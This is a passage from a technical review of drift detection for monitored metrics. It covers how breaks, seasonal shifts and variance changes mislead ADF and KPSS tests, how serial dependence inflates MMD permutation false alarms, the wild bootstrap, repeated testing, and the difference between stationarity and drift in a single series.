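A single jump can look like a unit root because its effect is permanent. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that standard tests cannot reject a unit root when a series is stationary around a trend that breaks, even in very large samples. When he allowed for one break, in level at the 1929 crash or in slope after the 1973 oil shock, most of the US economic series he studied appeared stationary, with those two events as the only lasting shocks. But for changes in level, Lopes says that the tests do reject a unit root once the sample is large enough, though they may have little power in small samples.

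Adding lagged differences makes the ADF test even more likely to mistake a shift in the mean for a unit root. Suppose a series has 1,000 independent observations with standard deviation 1, and its mean jumps by 5 halfway through. Without lagged differences, the ADF statistic is about −8.7, which clearly rejects a unit root. With four, it averages about −2.4, which is not enough to reject. The extra lags let the regression average out the noise in the last five values, so the next value looks like a continuation of the recent level.

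An operator who treats a large ADF p-value as an alarm may welcome this failure, but can't tell from the alarm whether the series jumped once some time ago or is still wandering.

KPSS responds to a jump more directly. For a jump of size δ after a fraction τ of the series, the jump adds about

nδ²τ²(1 − τ)² / (3s²)

to the statistic. With 480 observations, noise of standard deviation 1, a jump of 0.5 halfway through and 17 lags, the statistic averages about 1.3, well above the limit of 0.463. If the same jump comes 90% of the way through, the average is only about 0.35. KPSS is therefore least sensitive to recent jumps, which an operator most wants to catch.

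Breaks can also cause the opposite error. Leybourne, Mills and Newbold (1998), in *Spurious rejections by Dickey-Fuller tests in the presence of a break*, found that the test can falsely reject a unit root when the break comes early in the series. If a random walk jumps early, most of the series lies at the new level, and so does its average. In the regression with a constant, the jump then looks like a strong move back towards that average. When the jump dominates the series, it contributes about −1/(nτ) to φ̂, which is ten times larger for a jump at 5% of the series than for one at 50%.

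A change in slope can make a Dickey-Fuller test reject a true unit root too often or too rarely. In *Behaviour of Dickey-Fuller Unit Root Tests Under Trend Misspecification*, Kim, Leybourne and Newbold studied the version with a constant but no trend. They simulated 100 observations of a random walk around a line that rose by 0.6 noise standard deviations per step and then went flat. The test falsely rejected the unit root in 32% of series when the slope ended after 20 observations, 44% after 40 and 32% after 60. For a line that was flat first and rose later, they found that in large samples the test falsely rejects less often than the nominal 5%, wherever the break falls.

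The contrast is sharper for stationary noise around the line. As the sample grows, the probability that the test rejects a unit root goes to one if the trend comes first and to zero if it comes last. The test would therefore classify the share of refused payments as stationary if it had climbed for months and then levelled off, but not if it had only recently started to climb.

These results also undermine a more sensible rule than the one in the statsmodels tutorial. Analysts often conclude that a series is trend-stationary if ADF does not reject a unit root with only a constant but does with a trend. Kim and colleagues show that this works when the trend is an unbroken line but can fail when the trend has a break. In their example, the US money supply from 1991 to 2002, ADF with only a constant rejected a unit root (−3.01 against a critical value of −2.89). When they allowed the slope to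 change at an estimated date, the statistic was −2.01, far from even the 10% critical value of −4.08.

### Breaks in the seasonal pattern

Suppose the busiest day for refused payments moves from Friday to Monday, while the weekly average stays the same. Lopes set out to show that, contrary to common belief, this kind of shift can affect a unit-root test, which checks for long-term wandering.

He simulated 160 quarterly observations of a random walk with a seasonal pattern that changed halfway through. In the most extreme case, the quarterly means shifted alternately up and down by five noise standard deviations, leaving the yearly average unchanged. The regression included a trend and a fixed effect for each quarter. Without lagged differences, the test falsely rejected the unit root in 94% of series. The unmodelled seasonal shifts look like large shocks that reverse immediately, so the whole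 series appears to revert quickly.

Choosing the number of lagged differences from the data cut false rejections to 7%, but it did not solve the problem in general:

- For stationary series with coefficient 0.9, a seasonal change of the same size in two of the four quarters reduced the power of this version from 41% to 27%, because the procedure chose many more lags.
- For a random walk in which each shock largely reversed four quarters later, false rejections were already 27% without a seasonal change. They rose to 68% when two quarterly means moved by only one standard deviation.

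Letting the quarterly or weekday effects change in the regression is safer, but the operator must then know or estimate the date of the change.

### Changes in variance

Neither the ADF test nor the KPSS test reliably detects changes in variance. *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index* (2026) studies a Norwegian fisheries record from 1859 to 2012. A Dickey-Fuller test rejected a unit root (p < 0.01), but the estimated standard deviation of the series appears to drop around 1955, when trawling became the main fishing method in Norway. The study treats the change in variability as a separate question from whether the mean is stable.

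The ADF result does not indicate whether the variance has changed. Suppose the values are independent with mean zero, and their standard deviation rises from 1 to 3 halfway through. The previous value still does not help predict the next one, so φ is −1 throughout, as it would be with constant variance. ADF correctly rejects the unit root, but an operator who takes the rejection to mean that nothing has changed will miss the increase in variance.

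For KPSS, the change in variance affects both the partial sums and s². In large samples of independent values, the level statistic averages 1/6 if the variance is constant or changes once, at the midpoint. For any other pattern of variances, the average lies between 1/12 and 1/3, so the statistic does not keep growing with the sample size as it does after a jump in the mean. The false alarm rate can still move away from 5%. MMD with a characteristic kernel is better suited to this change because it compares the distributions on either side.

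*Fourier-type monitoring procedures* (2019) groups the ADF and KPSS tests under weak stationarity, which requires a constant variance. In practice, however, the tests are designed to detect only one violation of weak stationarity, a unit root.

### A derivation for the noisy sine wave

The earlier example of hourly payment volume shows how the tests treat a repeating signal. The following results are derived, not measured, for 480 hours of the daily cycle with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a change after 240 hours.

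**ADF.** Without noise, a sine wave with frequency ω satisfies

y_t = 2cos(ω)y_{t−1} − y_{t−2}

Its characteristic polynomial is p(z) = 1 − 2cos(ω)z + z², which has roots at e^(iω) and e^(−iω). Both lie on the unit circle, but neither equals 1. A unit root in the ADF sense requires p(1) = 0, as Steland defines it, and here p(1) = 2 − 2cos(ω). In ADF form the recurrence becomes

Δy_t = −p(1)y_{t−1} + Δy_{t−1}

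so φ = −p(1). For a daily cycle in hourly data, ω is 15 degrees and p(1) is 0.068.

A time shift does not change ω, so the same recurrence holds before and after the shift. It fails only in the two equations that use values from both sides. A slowdown replaces ω with cω, where 0 < c < 1, and moves both roots along the unit circle towards 1. At half speed, p(1) falls to 0.017, about a quarter of its original value.

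Noise changes the size of φ. With one lagged difference and noise variance ν times that of the wave, the regression estimates

φ = −(1 + ν − cos 2ω) / (1 + ν + cos ω)

Here ν = 0.5, so φ is −0.257 at full speed and −0.214 at half speed. The slowdown still moves φ towards zero, but much less than it does without noise.

The direction also depends on the number of lags. With 23 lagged differences, the regression spans a full day and φ is −1 for the original cycle. For a series that runs at half speed throughout, φ is −1.08, slightly further from zero.

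In the KPSS test, the partial sums of a sine wave rise and fall without building up, because the positive and negative halves of each cycle cancel. The distance between their highest and lowest points is cot(ω/2), or 7.6 for the daily cycle. A time shift leaves this distance unchanged within each stretch. A slowdown increases it roughly in proportion to 1/c, because each half-cycle lasts longer before the next one cancels it.

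| Second half of the series | p(1) without noise | Range of the partial sums without noise | ADF statistic, one lagged difference | KPSS statistic, no lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.068 | 7.6 | −6.9 | 0.12 |
| Shifted by six hours | 0.068 | 7.6 | −7.0 | 0.10 |
| Half speed | 0.017 | 15.3 | −6.5 | 0.21 |
| One tenth speed | 0.0007 | 76.4 | −6.4 | 3.1 |

The first two numerical columns describe the second half alone. The test statistics are approximate averages for the whole series.

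At the usual critical values, ADF rejects a unit root in all four cases, and KPSS rejects stationarity only for the most extreme slowdown. That rejection depends on the number of lags. With 17 lags, the KPSS statistic falls from 3.1 to about 0.46, almost exactly the critical value. The time shift slightly lowers the KPSS statistic because the partial sums in the second half happen to be centred closer to zero.

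A slowdown moves both statistics toward an alarm, so they can rank slowed series above unchanged ones even when no p-value crosses 0.05. This fits the experiments by Hinder and colleagues, in which both tests did quite well on slowdowns but could not detect time shifts.

### ADF in business-process logs

In *Visual Drift Detection for Event Sequence Data of Business Processes*, Yeshchenko, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2020) use ADF as one part of a drift monitor. The monitor takes a log of a business process, such as the steps in hospital patients' treatment, and divides it into windows. It then measures how well the cases in each window follow certain rules, for example that a sepsis assessment comes after general triage. This gives one time series per rule, and the monitor groups rules whose series change in similar ways.

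The system then uses a different method for each type of drift. Kernel change-point detection finds sudden drift, and autocorrelation finds recurring patterns. ADF is meant to find incremental and gradual drift, which the researchers say change-point methods miss. If ADF does not reject a unit root, the system treats the group as having a trend.

This use depends on leaving the trend term out of the regression. With the term included, ADF would usually class a steady rise as stationary if the series were long enough. Even without it, ADF can class a series with a weak trend as stationary, as it did above for the line with a slope of 0.002.

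The researchers divided the hospital log's 1,050 sepsis cases into 39 windows of 50 cases. For two groups of rules that changed erratically, ADF gave p-values of 0.000003 and 0.00008, and the researchers concluded that neither had an upward or downward trend. But the autocorrelations were negative at gaps of two to three windows and positive at six to seven, and the researchers identified a recurring drift in both groups. Both results can hold because, by the sine derivation, a cycle of six windows has p(1) = 2 − 2cos(60°) = 1, whereas a unit root requires p(1) = 0.

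With only 39 points in the series, a failure to reject a unit root may reflect low power instead of gradual drift. Neighbouring windows also shared half their cases, so their values would be correlated even if the cases were independent. The system's average F-score of 0.96 on artificial logs measures how well it located change points, not how reliably ADF identifies gradual drift.

### Monitoring for a unit root as data arrive

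A test designed for a complete series is more likely to raise a false alarm at some point if the operator reruns it after every new observation. Steland (2007), in *Monitoring Procedures to Detect Unit Roots and Stationarity*, adapted KPSS for continuous monitoring. This version gives recent partial sums more weight than old ones and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit. The operator sets a time horizon in advance, and the limit keeps the probability of any false alarm before that horizon at about 5%.

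In simulations with a horizon of 250 observations, the series began as a stationary process with coefficient 0.6 and became a random walk halfway through. The monitor detected the change in 74% of series when its weights extended back 125 observations, and in 91% when they extended back only 10. The shorter window also reduced the average delay among detected changes from 88 to 58 observations. When the change came three quarters of the way through, the shorter window raised the detection rate from 16% to 70%.

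The false-alarm limit held less well for strongly dependent data. With a memory of 50 observations, the monitor raised an alarm on 7% of stationary series with coefficient 0.6, but on 39% of those with coefficient 0.9.

A companion monitor looks for the reverse change, from a random walk to a stationary series. It could help confirm that a repair has worked, but it did poorly in Steland's simulations. When the change came halfway through, the monitor signalled it in only 3% to 7% of series, about as often as it would raise a false alarm with no change. The partial sums still contain everything the random walk accumulated, so the stationary values that follow have little effect. When the change came after a tenth of the observations, the monitor detected it in 21% to 39% of series. Steland's other monitor, based on the Dickey-Fuller statistic, has the same purpose and corrects its limits for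 dependence between the errors.

Later monitors detect more kinds of change. In *Sequential Monitoring for Changes from Stationarity to Mild Non-stationarity*, Horváth, Liu and colleagues (2018) combine cumulative sums with KPSS-type statistics. They prove that their methods eventually detect changes in the mean, changes in volatility and shifts towards a unit root, and apply them to economic production data and the S&P 500 share index.

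*Sequential Monitoring for Explosive Volatility Regimes* (Horváth, Trapani and Wang, 2024) presents a method designed to detect a switch between stable and explosive volatility, which the ordinary ADF and KPSS tests can easily miss. The method monitors the variance itself, using a GARCH model, in which the variance of each value depends on the size of recent shocks. The historical data need not be stationary.

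The ordinary ADF and KPSS tests also take only one scalar series at a time. Suppose an operator tracks the daily share of refused payments and the daily number of customer complaints, and the correlation between them changes from 0.9 to −0.9. If the distribution of each series on its own stays the same, testing them separately cannot reveal the change, however much data the operator collects. An MMD test on the daily pairs could detect it.

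## False alarms from serial dependence and repeated testing

Operators usually set the threshold for an MMD test on a daily metric by shuffling the pooled observations. This works when the observations are independent, as unrelated payments are, but it can fail badly when each day's value resembles the previous day's. Repeating the test every day also makes false alarms accumulate, even when each test has the right error rate.

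### The premise of the permutation test

Shuffling gives a valid threshold if the pooled observations are exchangeable when nothing has changed. The limit on false alarms then holds at any sample size, as *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes. Independent observations from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones. For example, if one unknown exchange rate scales every payment in both windows, the payments are dependent but still exchangeable.

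When dependence fades with time, shuffling the series disrupts it. If each day resembles the last, for example, neighbouring values are close together in the original series but usually not in a shuffled one. Romano and Tirlea (2020) point out in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* that a stationary series whose dependence ends after a fixed number of steps is exchangeable only if its values are fully independent.

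Such a series can fail the test even when both windows have the same distribution, because shuffling tests whether all orderings are equally likely. Romano and Tirlea study a related case, a permutation test for zero correlation between neighbouring values. When the values are uncorrelated but otherwise dependent, its false-rejection rate can come arbitrarily close to 100%. *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* compares segments with an MMD permutation test and accordingly states an exact level only for independent, identically distributed observations.

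### 200 points with the information of 11

Suppose each value of a metric is ρ times the previous one plus independent noise, a model known as AR(1). Values h steps apart then have correlation ρ^h. If each value has variance σ², the mean of n values has variance

(σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − h/n) ρ^h]

where h runs from 1 to n − 1. For independent data the bracket is 1. For long windows it approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 19 when ρ = 0.9. In a window of 200 points it is 18.1, so the mean is about as uncertain as the mean of 11 independent values. Statisticians call this number the *effective sample size*.

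Shuffling separates neighbouring observations, so the shuffled windows behave almost like independent data. With ρ = 0.9 and two adjacent windows of 200 observations, the difference between the window means has a standard deviation of about 0.10σ after shuffling, compared with 0.42σ in the original order, even when there is no drift. The approximate false alarm rates below are for a two-sided comparison of means, with the threshold set by shuffling at the 5% level.

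| Correlation between neighbours | Effective size of 200 points | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 164 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 108 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 36 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 11 | 65% |

Longer windows don't help, because the real and the shuffled differences shrink at the same rate.

MMD with a Gaussian kernel has the same problem. With bandwidth 1, standard normal values and ρ = 0.9, the biased MMD² between adjacent windows of 200 averages about 0.05 when nothing has changed. Independent data would give 0.004. A real shift of half a standard deviation has an MMD² of 0.047, so on this series the operator would see a value of that size on an ordinary day. (KCP needs a larger penalty on dependent data for the same reason.)

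The effective sample size also depends on what the operator measures. In this series, squared values h steps apart have correlation 0.81^h, so the variance of their average is about 9.5 times what it would be if the points were independent. The same 200 points therefore carry as much information about the spread as about 21 independent ones.

### Thinning and block permutation

The simplest fix is *thinning*, which keeps only every k-th observation. With ρ = 0.9, keeping every 22nd value lowers the correlation between neighbours to 0.1, but leaves only nine of 200 points. This loses less information about the mean than the drop from 200 to nine suggests, because the 200 correlated values carried only as much as 11 independent ones would. It loses more than half of the information about the spread.

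*Block permutation* keeps all the data. The operator cuts the pooled series into blocks of consecutive values and shuffles the blocks whole, which preserves most of the short-range dependence. The block length is hard to choose. With ρ = 0.9 and two windows of 200, blocks of 10 still break up much of the dependence, and the false-alarm rate falls only from 65% to about 21%. Blocks of 50 come much closer to the right spread, but eight blocks can be split evenly between the two windows in only 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With blocks of 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3, so the test can never reject.

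Some tests shift one series in time relative to another and leave the order within each intact. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes this as a special case of permutation that preserves temporal dependence. This method is suitable for testing whether two series are related, but useless for comparing their distributions with MMD, because shifting a window's values in time changes only their order, which MMD ignores.

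Another option is to divide the statistic by a standard error that allows for dependence. Romano and Tirlea prove that, for their correlation test, shuffling then gives the right threshold in large samples, and an exact one if the data are independent. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) extends the approach to regression. The standard error is hard to estimate because doing so requires estimating the dependence.

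### The wild bootstrap for MMD

Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, avoid shuffling altogether. For two windows of n points each, their method works as follows:

1. Pair the observations as zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), and for every i and j compute h(zᵢ, zⱼ) = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ). The average of h is MMD²_b, and the test statistic is n times that average.
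2. Generate a random series of multipliers, W_t = e^(−1/l) W_{t−1} + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) ε_t, where the ε_t are independent standard normal draws.
3. Multiply each h(zᵢ, zⱼ) by WᵢWⱼ and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and reject if the real statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the randomised ones.

The multipliers average zero and change slowly, at a rate set by the length l. Neighbouring observations therefore get nearly the same multiplier, which preserves their dependence. Over the whole window, positive and negative multipliers largely cancel any consistent difference between x and y, so the randomised values approximate what the statistic would be without drift.

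Chwialkowski and colleagues tried the method on output from a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that draws from a distribution by updating one coordinate at a time. Successive draws are dependent, with a correlation of about 0.88 in this experiment. All samples had 500 points and came from the same distribution, so every rejection was a false alarm.

| Samples compared | Permutation | Wild bootstrap | Wild bootstrap, centred multipliers |
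|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and independent | 4.0% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Independent and Gibbs | 52.8% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Gibbs and Gibbs | 68.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

They also compared synthetic sounds with the same pitch, treating each period of the sound wave as one observation. When the sounds had the same distribution, the permutation test rejected 97% to 99% of the time. A version of the wild bootstrap for unequal samples lowered this false alarm rate to 14.5% with samples of 300 and 200 periods, and to 11.4% with 900 and 600. Its power rose from 60% to 99.5% as the samples grew.

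The method removes most of the false alarms, but not always all of them, and it loses power on short windows. With n = 200 and l = 20, the length used in these experiments, a real difference adds 200 · MMD² to the statistic, but it also adds 36 · MMD² to the randomised values on average, and more than 138 · MMD² in one case out of twenty. Centring the multipliers so that they sum to zero removes this loss of power, but in the Gibbs experiments it raised the false-alarm rate to about 10%.

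The theory assumes that each series is stationary, that its dependence fades fast enough, and that l grows with the sample but more slowly. For unequal samples, the proof also assumes that the two series are independent of each other. Adjacent windows of one metric are only approximately independent, though a gap between them would help.

*Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes* (2020) treats the stationarity assumption as a limitation to overcome. Two newer papers extend the bootstrap. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) proves that a version with moving-average multipliers works under a different form of weak dependence, and *Tests for Independence of High-Dimensional Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) develops a "second-order" version for non-stationary series. Both papers test whether two series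 are independent, so neither provides a ready-made replacement for the MMD permutation test.

### Shuffled thresholds on real streams

Prati and Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, measured the effect of calibrating a detector on shuffled data and then running it on data in their original order. Their detectors track a classifier's recall (the share of positive cases it catches) and specificity (the share of negative cases it clears) rather than MMD, but the problem with the threshold is the same.

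Researchers trained one classifier on electricity-market records and another on flight delays, froze both, and set the alarm thresholds so that 5% of runs on shuffled data would contain a false alarm. When the records within each class kept their original order, between 68% and 99% of runs contained one. Recalibrating on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then had almost no power to detect a fault injected by scrambling the classifier's most important inputs.

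Part of the failure may be real drift. Electricity markets change, and a detector that reacts to this is doing its job. To separate the two causes, Prati and Faria estimated how much serial dependence inflated the variance and corrected the main detector for it:

| Stream | False alarms before | False alarms after | Power before | Power after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 99% | 22% to 25% | 91% to 97% | 9% to 29% |
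| Flights | 73% to 78% | 45% to 51% | 91% to 95% | 60% to 81% |

They conclude that dependence explains part of the false alarms and attribute the rest to real drift, which the experiment could not isolate. The correction also counts any slow drift left in the data as dependence. When they estimated the inflation from a 600-step warm-up period, as an operator would have to, false alarms stayed at 56% to 74% because the short period missed the long-range correlations.

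Their measurements also show that the AR(1) formula can understate variance inflation. For recall on the electricity stream, the formula gave an inflation of 5.3 based on the correlation between neighbouring values. The full set of correlations gave 20.8, because the measured correlations faded more slowly than ρ^h. An operator who used the formula would have overestimated the effective sample size about fourfold.

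### Benchmarks with no serial correlation

Many published false-alarm rates come from artificial streams with little or no serial dependence. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three popular stream generators from the Ljung-Box test, which checks for correlation between a series and its own past. At the 5% level, the test found no serial correlation in the features or labels of SEA and Sine. It found correlation in two of RandomRBF's four features but not in the label. In two real streams, electricity prices and weather records, every feature and the label had serial correlation, with p-values below 0.001.

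SEA and Sine test a detector's false-alarm rate only on data where shuffling the records is harmless, so a 5% rate there may not hold when records depend on earlier ones. CaDrift is meant to test that case. It generates each feature from its causes in a randomly built causal graph and adds noise that carries over from one record to the next, so the operator can set the amount of dependence and the times of drift separately.

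The Ljung-Box p-values do not measure how serious the dependence is. In CaDrift's own streams, carry-over noise with a coefficient of only 0.1 made every feature significant, but in the table above a correlation of 0.1 raises the false-alarm rate only from 5% to 8%. Some of the correlation in the real streams may also come from drift, because a slowly moving mean makes neighbouring values similar.

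Barboza and colleagues also computed MMD between batches of each stream. They found values generally below 0.1 for SEA and RandomRBF, and much more variable values for CaDrift and the real streams. They took this as evidence that the distributions of CaDrift and the real streams change more over time. That may be so, but serial dependence raises MMD between batches even without drift, as it did twelvefold in the AR(1) example.

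### Thirty checks at 5%

Even with independent data and a correct threshold, a monitor that tests every day will eventually raise a false alarm. In 30 independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and the expected number is 1.5.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of checks. With 30 checks, each raises an alarm only if p < 0.0017, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. For a normal test, the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.14, so the power to detect a shift of three standard errors on a given day falls from 85% to 44%. A permutation test with B shuffles has a smallest possible p-value of 1/(B + 1), so it needs at least 599 shuffles to reach the corrected level.

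A stricter significance level does not correct for serial dependence, so the operator has to account for the dependence first. In the AR(1) example with ρ = 0.9, a comparison of means with the corrected threshold would still raise a false alarm about 46% of the time.

The checks are rarely independent. Overlapping windows share most of their data, and comparisons with one fixed reference share its sampling error, so false alarms tend to cluster. This makes the 79% too high, but the correct figure is hard to derive. Prati and Faria used simulation to measure false alarms for their detector. Their default threshold of 11.83 gives a single check a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%, yet 8% to 68% of runs on streams without drift contained an alarm, depending on how quickly the detector discounted old data. In one setting, keeping that share at 5% required a threshold of 12.0 for streams of 1,000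 observations and 20.8 for streams of 3,000.

### A 30-day monitoring experiment

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated daily monitoring on Adult Income, a table of about 30,000 US census records with 14 features. Each day's batch was a random sample, so the experiment covers repeated testing without serial dependence. For batches of 50 to 500 records, Singh counted how many of 30 drift-free days had a false alarm, and repeated each setting with five random seeds.

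The population stability index, with the customary cut-off of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on an average of 12.2 days with batches of 150, and on none with batches of 500. A fixed cut-off makes false alarms likely in small batches because, with ten bins and a large reference sample, the index for a single feature averages roughly 9/n when nothing has changed, where n is the batch size. At n = 50 that average is 0.18, close to the cut-off. MMD and the feature-wise KS tests raised at most 0.4 false alarms per 30 days on average.

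In the drift experiment, Singh gradually raised values in the age column by up to 20 years over ten days. The table gives the share of drift days on which each method raised an alarm. LSDD is a kernel method that estimates the difference between two densities. The classifier method checks whether a classifier can distinguish reference records from current ones.

| Method | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
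|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% |
| Population stability index | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% |
| LSDD | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% |
| Classifier | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Singh attributes MMD's complete failure to its default kernel settings. Irrelevant features dilute a change in one column, but this alone is unlikely to explain a detection rate of zero. The 20-year shift in age is about 1.5 standard deviations. If the 14 features were independent, normal and scaled to the same spread, a kernel with the median bandwidth would give an MMD² of about 0.045 for this shift. With batches of 200 and Singh's reference of 2,000, that is about 20 times the average MMD² without drift.

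A more likely cause is the scale of the features. Singh's list of preprocessing steps includes no rescaling, and the table has a census-weight column with values in the hundreds of thousands. If that column went into the kernel unscaled, it would dominate every distance, and a 20-year difference in age would have no visible effect. LSDD could have avoided the problem if its software standardised the columns first. An operator should therefore rescale the features before concluding that MMD can't detect a change in one of them.

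Singh's results on the Bonferroni correction are unreliable. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables give identical counts with and without it for every method and batch size. Singh also gives the corrected level for 14 features as 0.007, which is the level for seven features. The correct value is 0.05/14, or 0.0036.

MMD tests all 14 features at once, so any correction should be for the 30 days of testing, not the number of features. Correcting for the number of features does make sense for the KS tests, but their supposedly uncorrected counts look too low. Fourteen independent tests at 5% would raise at least one false alarm on about half of all days, or 15 in 30, not 0.4. The software may have applied a correction in both runs, which would also explain the identical counts.

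### What repeated alarms cost

Many systems retrain their model automatically after each alarm, so a false alarm can reduce accuracy as well as waste an engineer's time. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the flight-delay data. A detector that monitors the model's error rate raised 36 alarms, and the model, retrained after each one, predicted whether a flight would be late with 48.64% accuracy. With a threshold that adapted to the results of earlier alarms, the same detector raised three alarms and accuracy rose to 58.31%.

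After each alarm, the method runs three models side by side for a while: one adapted to the previous batch of data, one adapted to the current batch, and one left alone. If the unadapted model does best, the method treats the alarm as false and raises the threshold. An advantage is that it judges an alarm by whether acting on it helped. But nobody knows when the flight data drifted, so the 33 alarms that disappeared were not necessarily false. Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from choosing the best of three models. The method also needs labels soon after each alarm, which the operator of a fraud model does not have.

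## Change in one observed series and stationarity of a process

Serial dependence distorts the thresholds of drift tests and makes drift harder to define. For independent data, drift is the same as non-stationarity. In December 2023, Hinder and colleagues argued against applying this definition to a single dependent series, as many researchers do. Stationarity is a property of a random process, meaning all the series that could have been produced and their probabilities, but a monitor receives only one of those series. A process can be stationary even though every series it produces changes abruptly, and some non-stationary processes produce only unsurprising series.

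Time-series analysts want to learn the laws of the process behind a series. *Statistics and modelling of order patterns in univariate time series* (2022) states, "We are not interested in the time series for its own sake." Analysts have only one series to learn from, so they usually assume that the laws stay fixed. An operator tracking refused payments, however, cares about this particular series and whether a model fitted to its past still works.

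### A sign that flips once

Suppose someone reverses the wiring of a sensor once, at an unknown moment. Let time run from 0 to 1, and let the series take the value −1 or 1 and change sign exactly once, at a time C drawn uniformly from that interval. Let p be the probability that the series ends at −1. It then starts at −1 with probability 1 − p. The value at time t is −1 in two cases:

- The flip has already happened (probability t) and the final sign is −1 (probability p).
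- The flip is still to come (probability 1 − t) and the starting sign is −1 (probability 1 − p).

The flip time and the signs are independent, so

P(X_t = −1) = tp + (1 − t)(1 − p)

The paper gives the complementary expression, t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p, which is the probability of +1. This error does not affect the conclusion.

If p = 0.9, the probability of −1 rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9, so every moment is a change point of the process, although each series jumps only once. If p = 0.5, both starting signs are equally likely, and the probability of −1 is 0.5 at every time. The process is then stationary even though every series still jumps once, because upward and downward jumps cancel in the average over all possible series.

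### A labelling rule redrawn every N steps

The second example is a stream of labelled records. The inputs X_t are independent and uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d. The label y_t is 1 if w_t · X_t > 0 and 0 otherwise, so the weight vector w_t sets the labelling rule. This vector stays the same for N steps, and then an independent draw from a standard normal distribution replaces it.

Since w and −w are equally likely, any given input has label 1 with probability one half at every time, averaged over the possible rules. The pair (X_t, y_t) therefore always has the same distribution, so the process is stationary in the single-time sense. But a classifier that has learned the current rule perfectly will be right only half the time, on average, after the next redraw.

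In this example, records at least N steps apart are independent, which rules out long memory as the explanation. The process is *mixing*, meaning that dependence between values fades at a controlled rate as they get further apart, and statisticians usually regard such processes as well behaved.

### A sine wave with a random phase

The third example is X_t = sin(t + U), with the phase U uniform between 0 and 2π − ε. If ε = 0, the phase is uniform over the full cycle. Moving forward in time adds a constant to the phase, which leaves it uniform over the cycle, so the process is stationary. *Detection of Aliasing in Persistent Signals* describes the same construction for any periodic waveform. If 0 < ε ≤ π, some phases are missing and the mean varies with time. With ε = π, the mean is about 0.64 at t = 0 and −0.64 at t = π.

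Each series is an ordinary sine wave in either case. Its values at two randomly chosen times determine the phase with probability 1, since the first value leaves at most two candidate phases and the second rules one out. A model given the phase can predict the rest of the series exactly. Hinder and colleagues conclude that drift in dependent data should mean an unexpected change, one that a model cannot handle without retraining. They propose replacing stationarity with a property called consistency.

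The flip and the sine wave are similar. If a square wave changes sign once per unit of time and has a random phase, a one-unit record of it is exactly the flip process with a fair starting sign. We therefore cannot tell from a record of that length whether the sensor's wiring was reversed for good or the signal is halfway through a regular cycle.

### One value from each of many series

An operator with many series can learn about the process itself. Suppose the operator has a thousand independent series from the same process and takes one value from each, at a time drawn at random for that series. The pairs of time and value are independent because each comes from a different series, and a value taken at time t has the distribution of X_t. Hinder and colleagues prove that these pairs have drift, in the sense used for independent data, exactly when the process is non-stationary. Differences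 confined to times that have zero probability of being sampled do not count.

In the flip example with p = 0.9, the share of sampled values equal to −1 would rise from about 10% near the start to about 90% near the end. With p = 0.5, the share would stay at about half throughout, so if the series came from a thousand sensors that each reversed once, the sample would not reveal the faults.

The theorem also requires the series to be independent. An outage or public holiday affects all the card terminals on a network, so pooling their values would not remove the dependence.

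The theorem uses one value per series, so it deals only with single-time stationarity. Hinder and colleagues (2019) linked drift to strict stationarity by treating a group of values as one data point and its displacement in time as the timestamp. If no group has drift and every displacement has a positive probability of being sampled, the process is strictly stationary.

### Ergodicity

With only one series, averages over time have to replace averages over many series. This works if the process is *ergodic*, meaning that the time average of any suitable function of the series converges to its expected value.

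In the flip example, the time average of one series does not match the expected value of the process, however densely the operator samples the series. The time average is either 1 − 2C or 2C − 1, which can be anything from −1 to 1. If the starting sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected value is 0 at every time.

Ergodicity helps less than its definition suggests. Hinder and colleagues note that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and that results for ergodic and mixing processes usually require an unlimited time horizon. Ryabko (2011), in *Uniform hypothesis testing for finite-valued stationary processes*, cites the result that if two series are known only to be stationary and ergodic, no test can reliably determine whether they come from the same process, even as the amount of data grows without limit. A two-sample test such as MMD therefore needs stronger assumptions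 about how dependence fades.

The sine wave with a uniform phase is ergodic in the ordinary sense, because over many cycles every series spends the same share of time at each height. But the average of values taken at the same point in every cycle depends on the phase and generally differs from the expected value of 0. Gardner (2025), in *On cycloergodicity*, calls the missing property "cycloergodicity". He points out that a stationary and even ergodic process can lack it, and that its series can then contain cycles that do not appear in the probabilities of the process.

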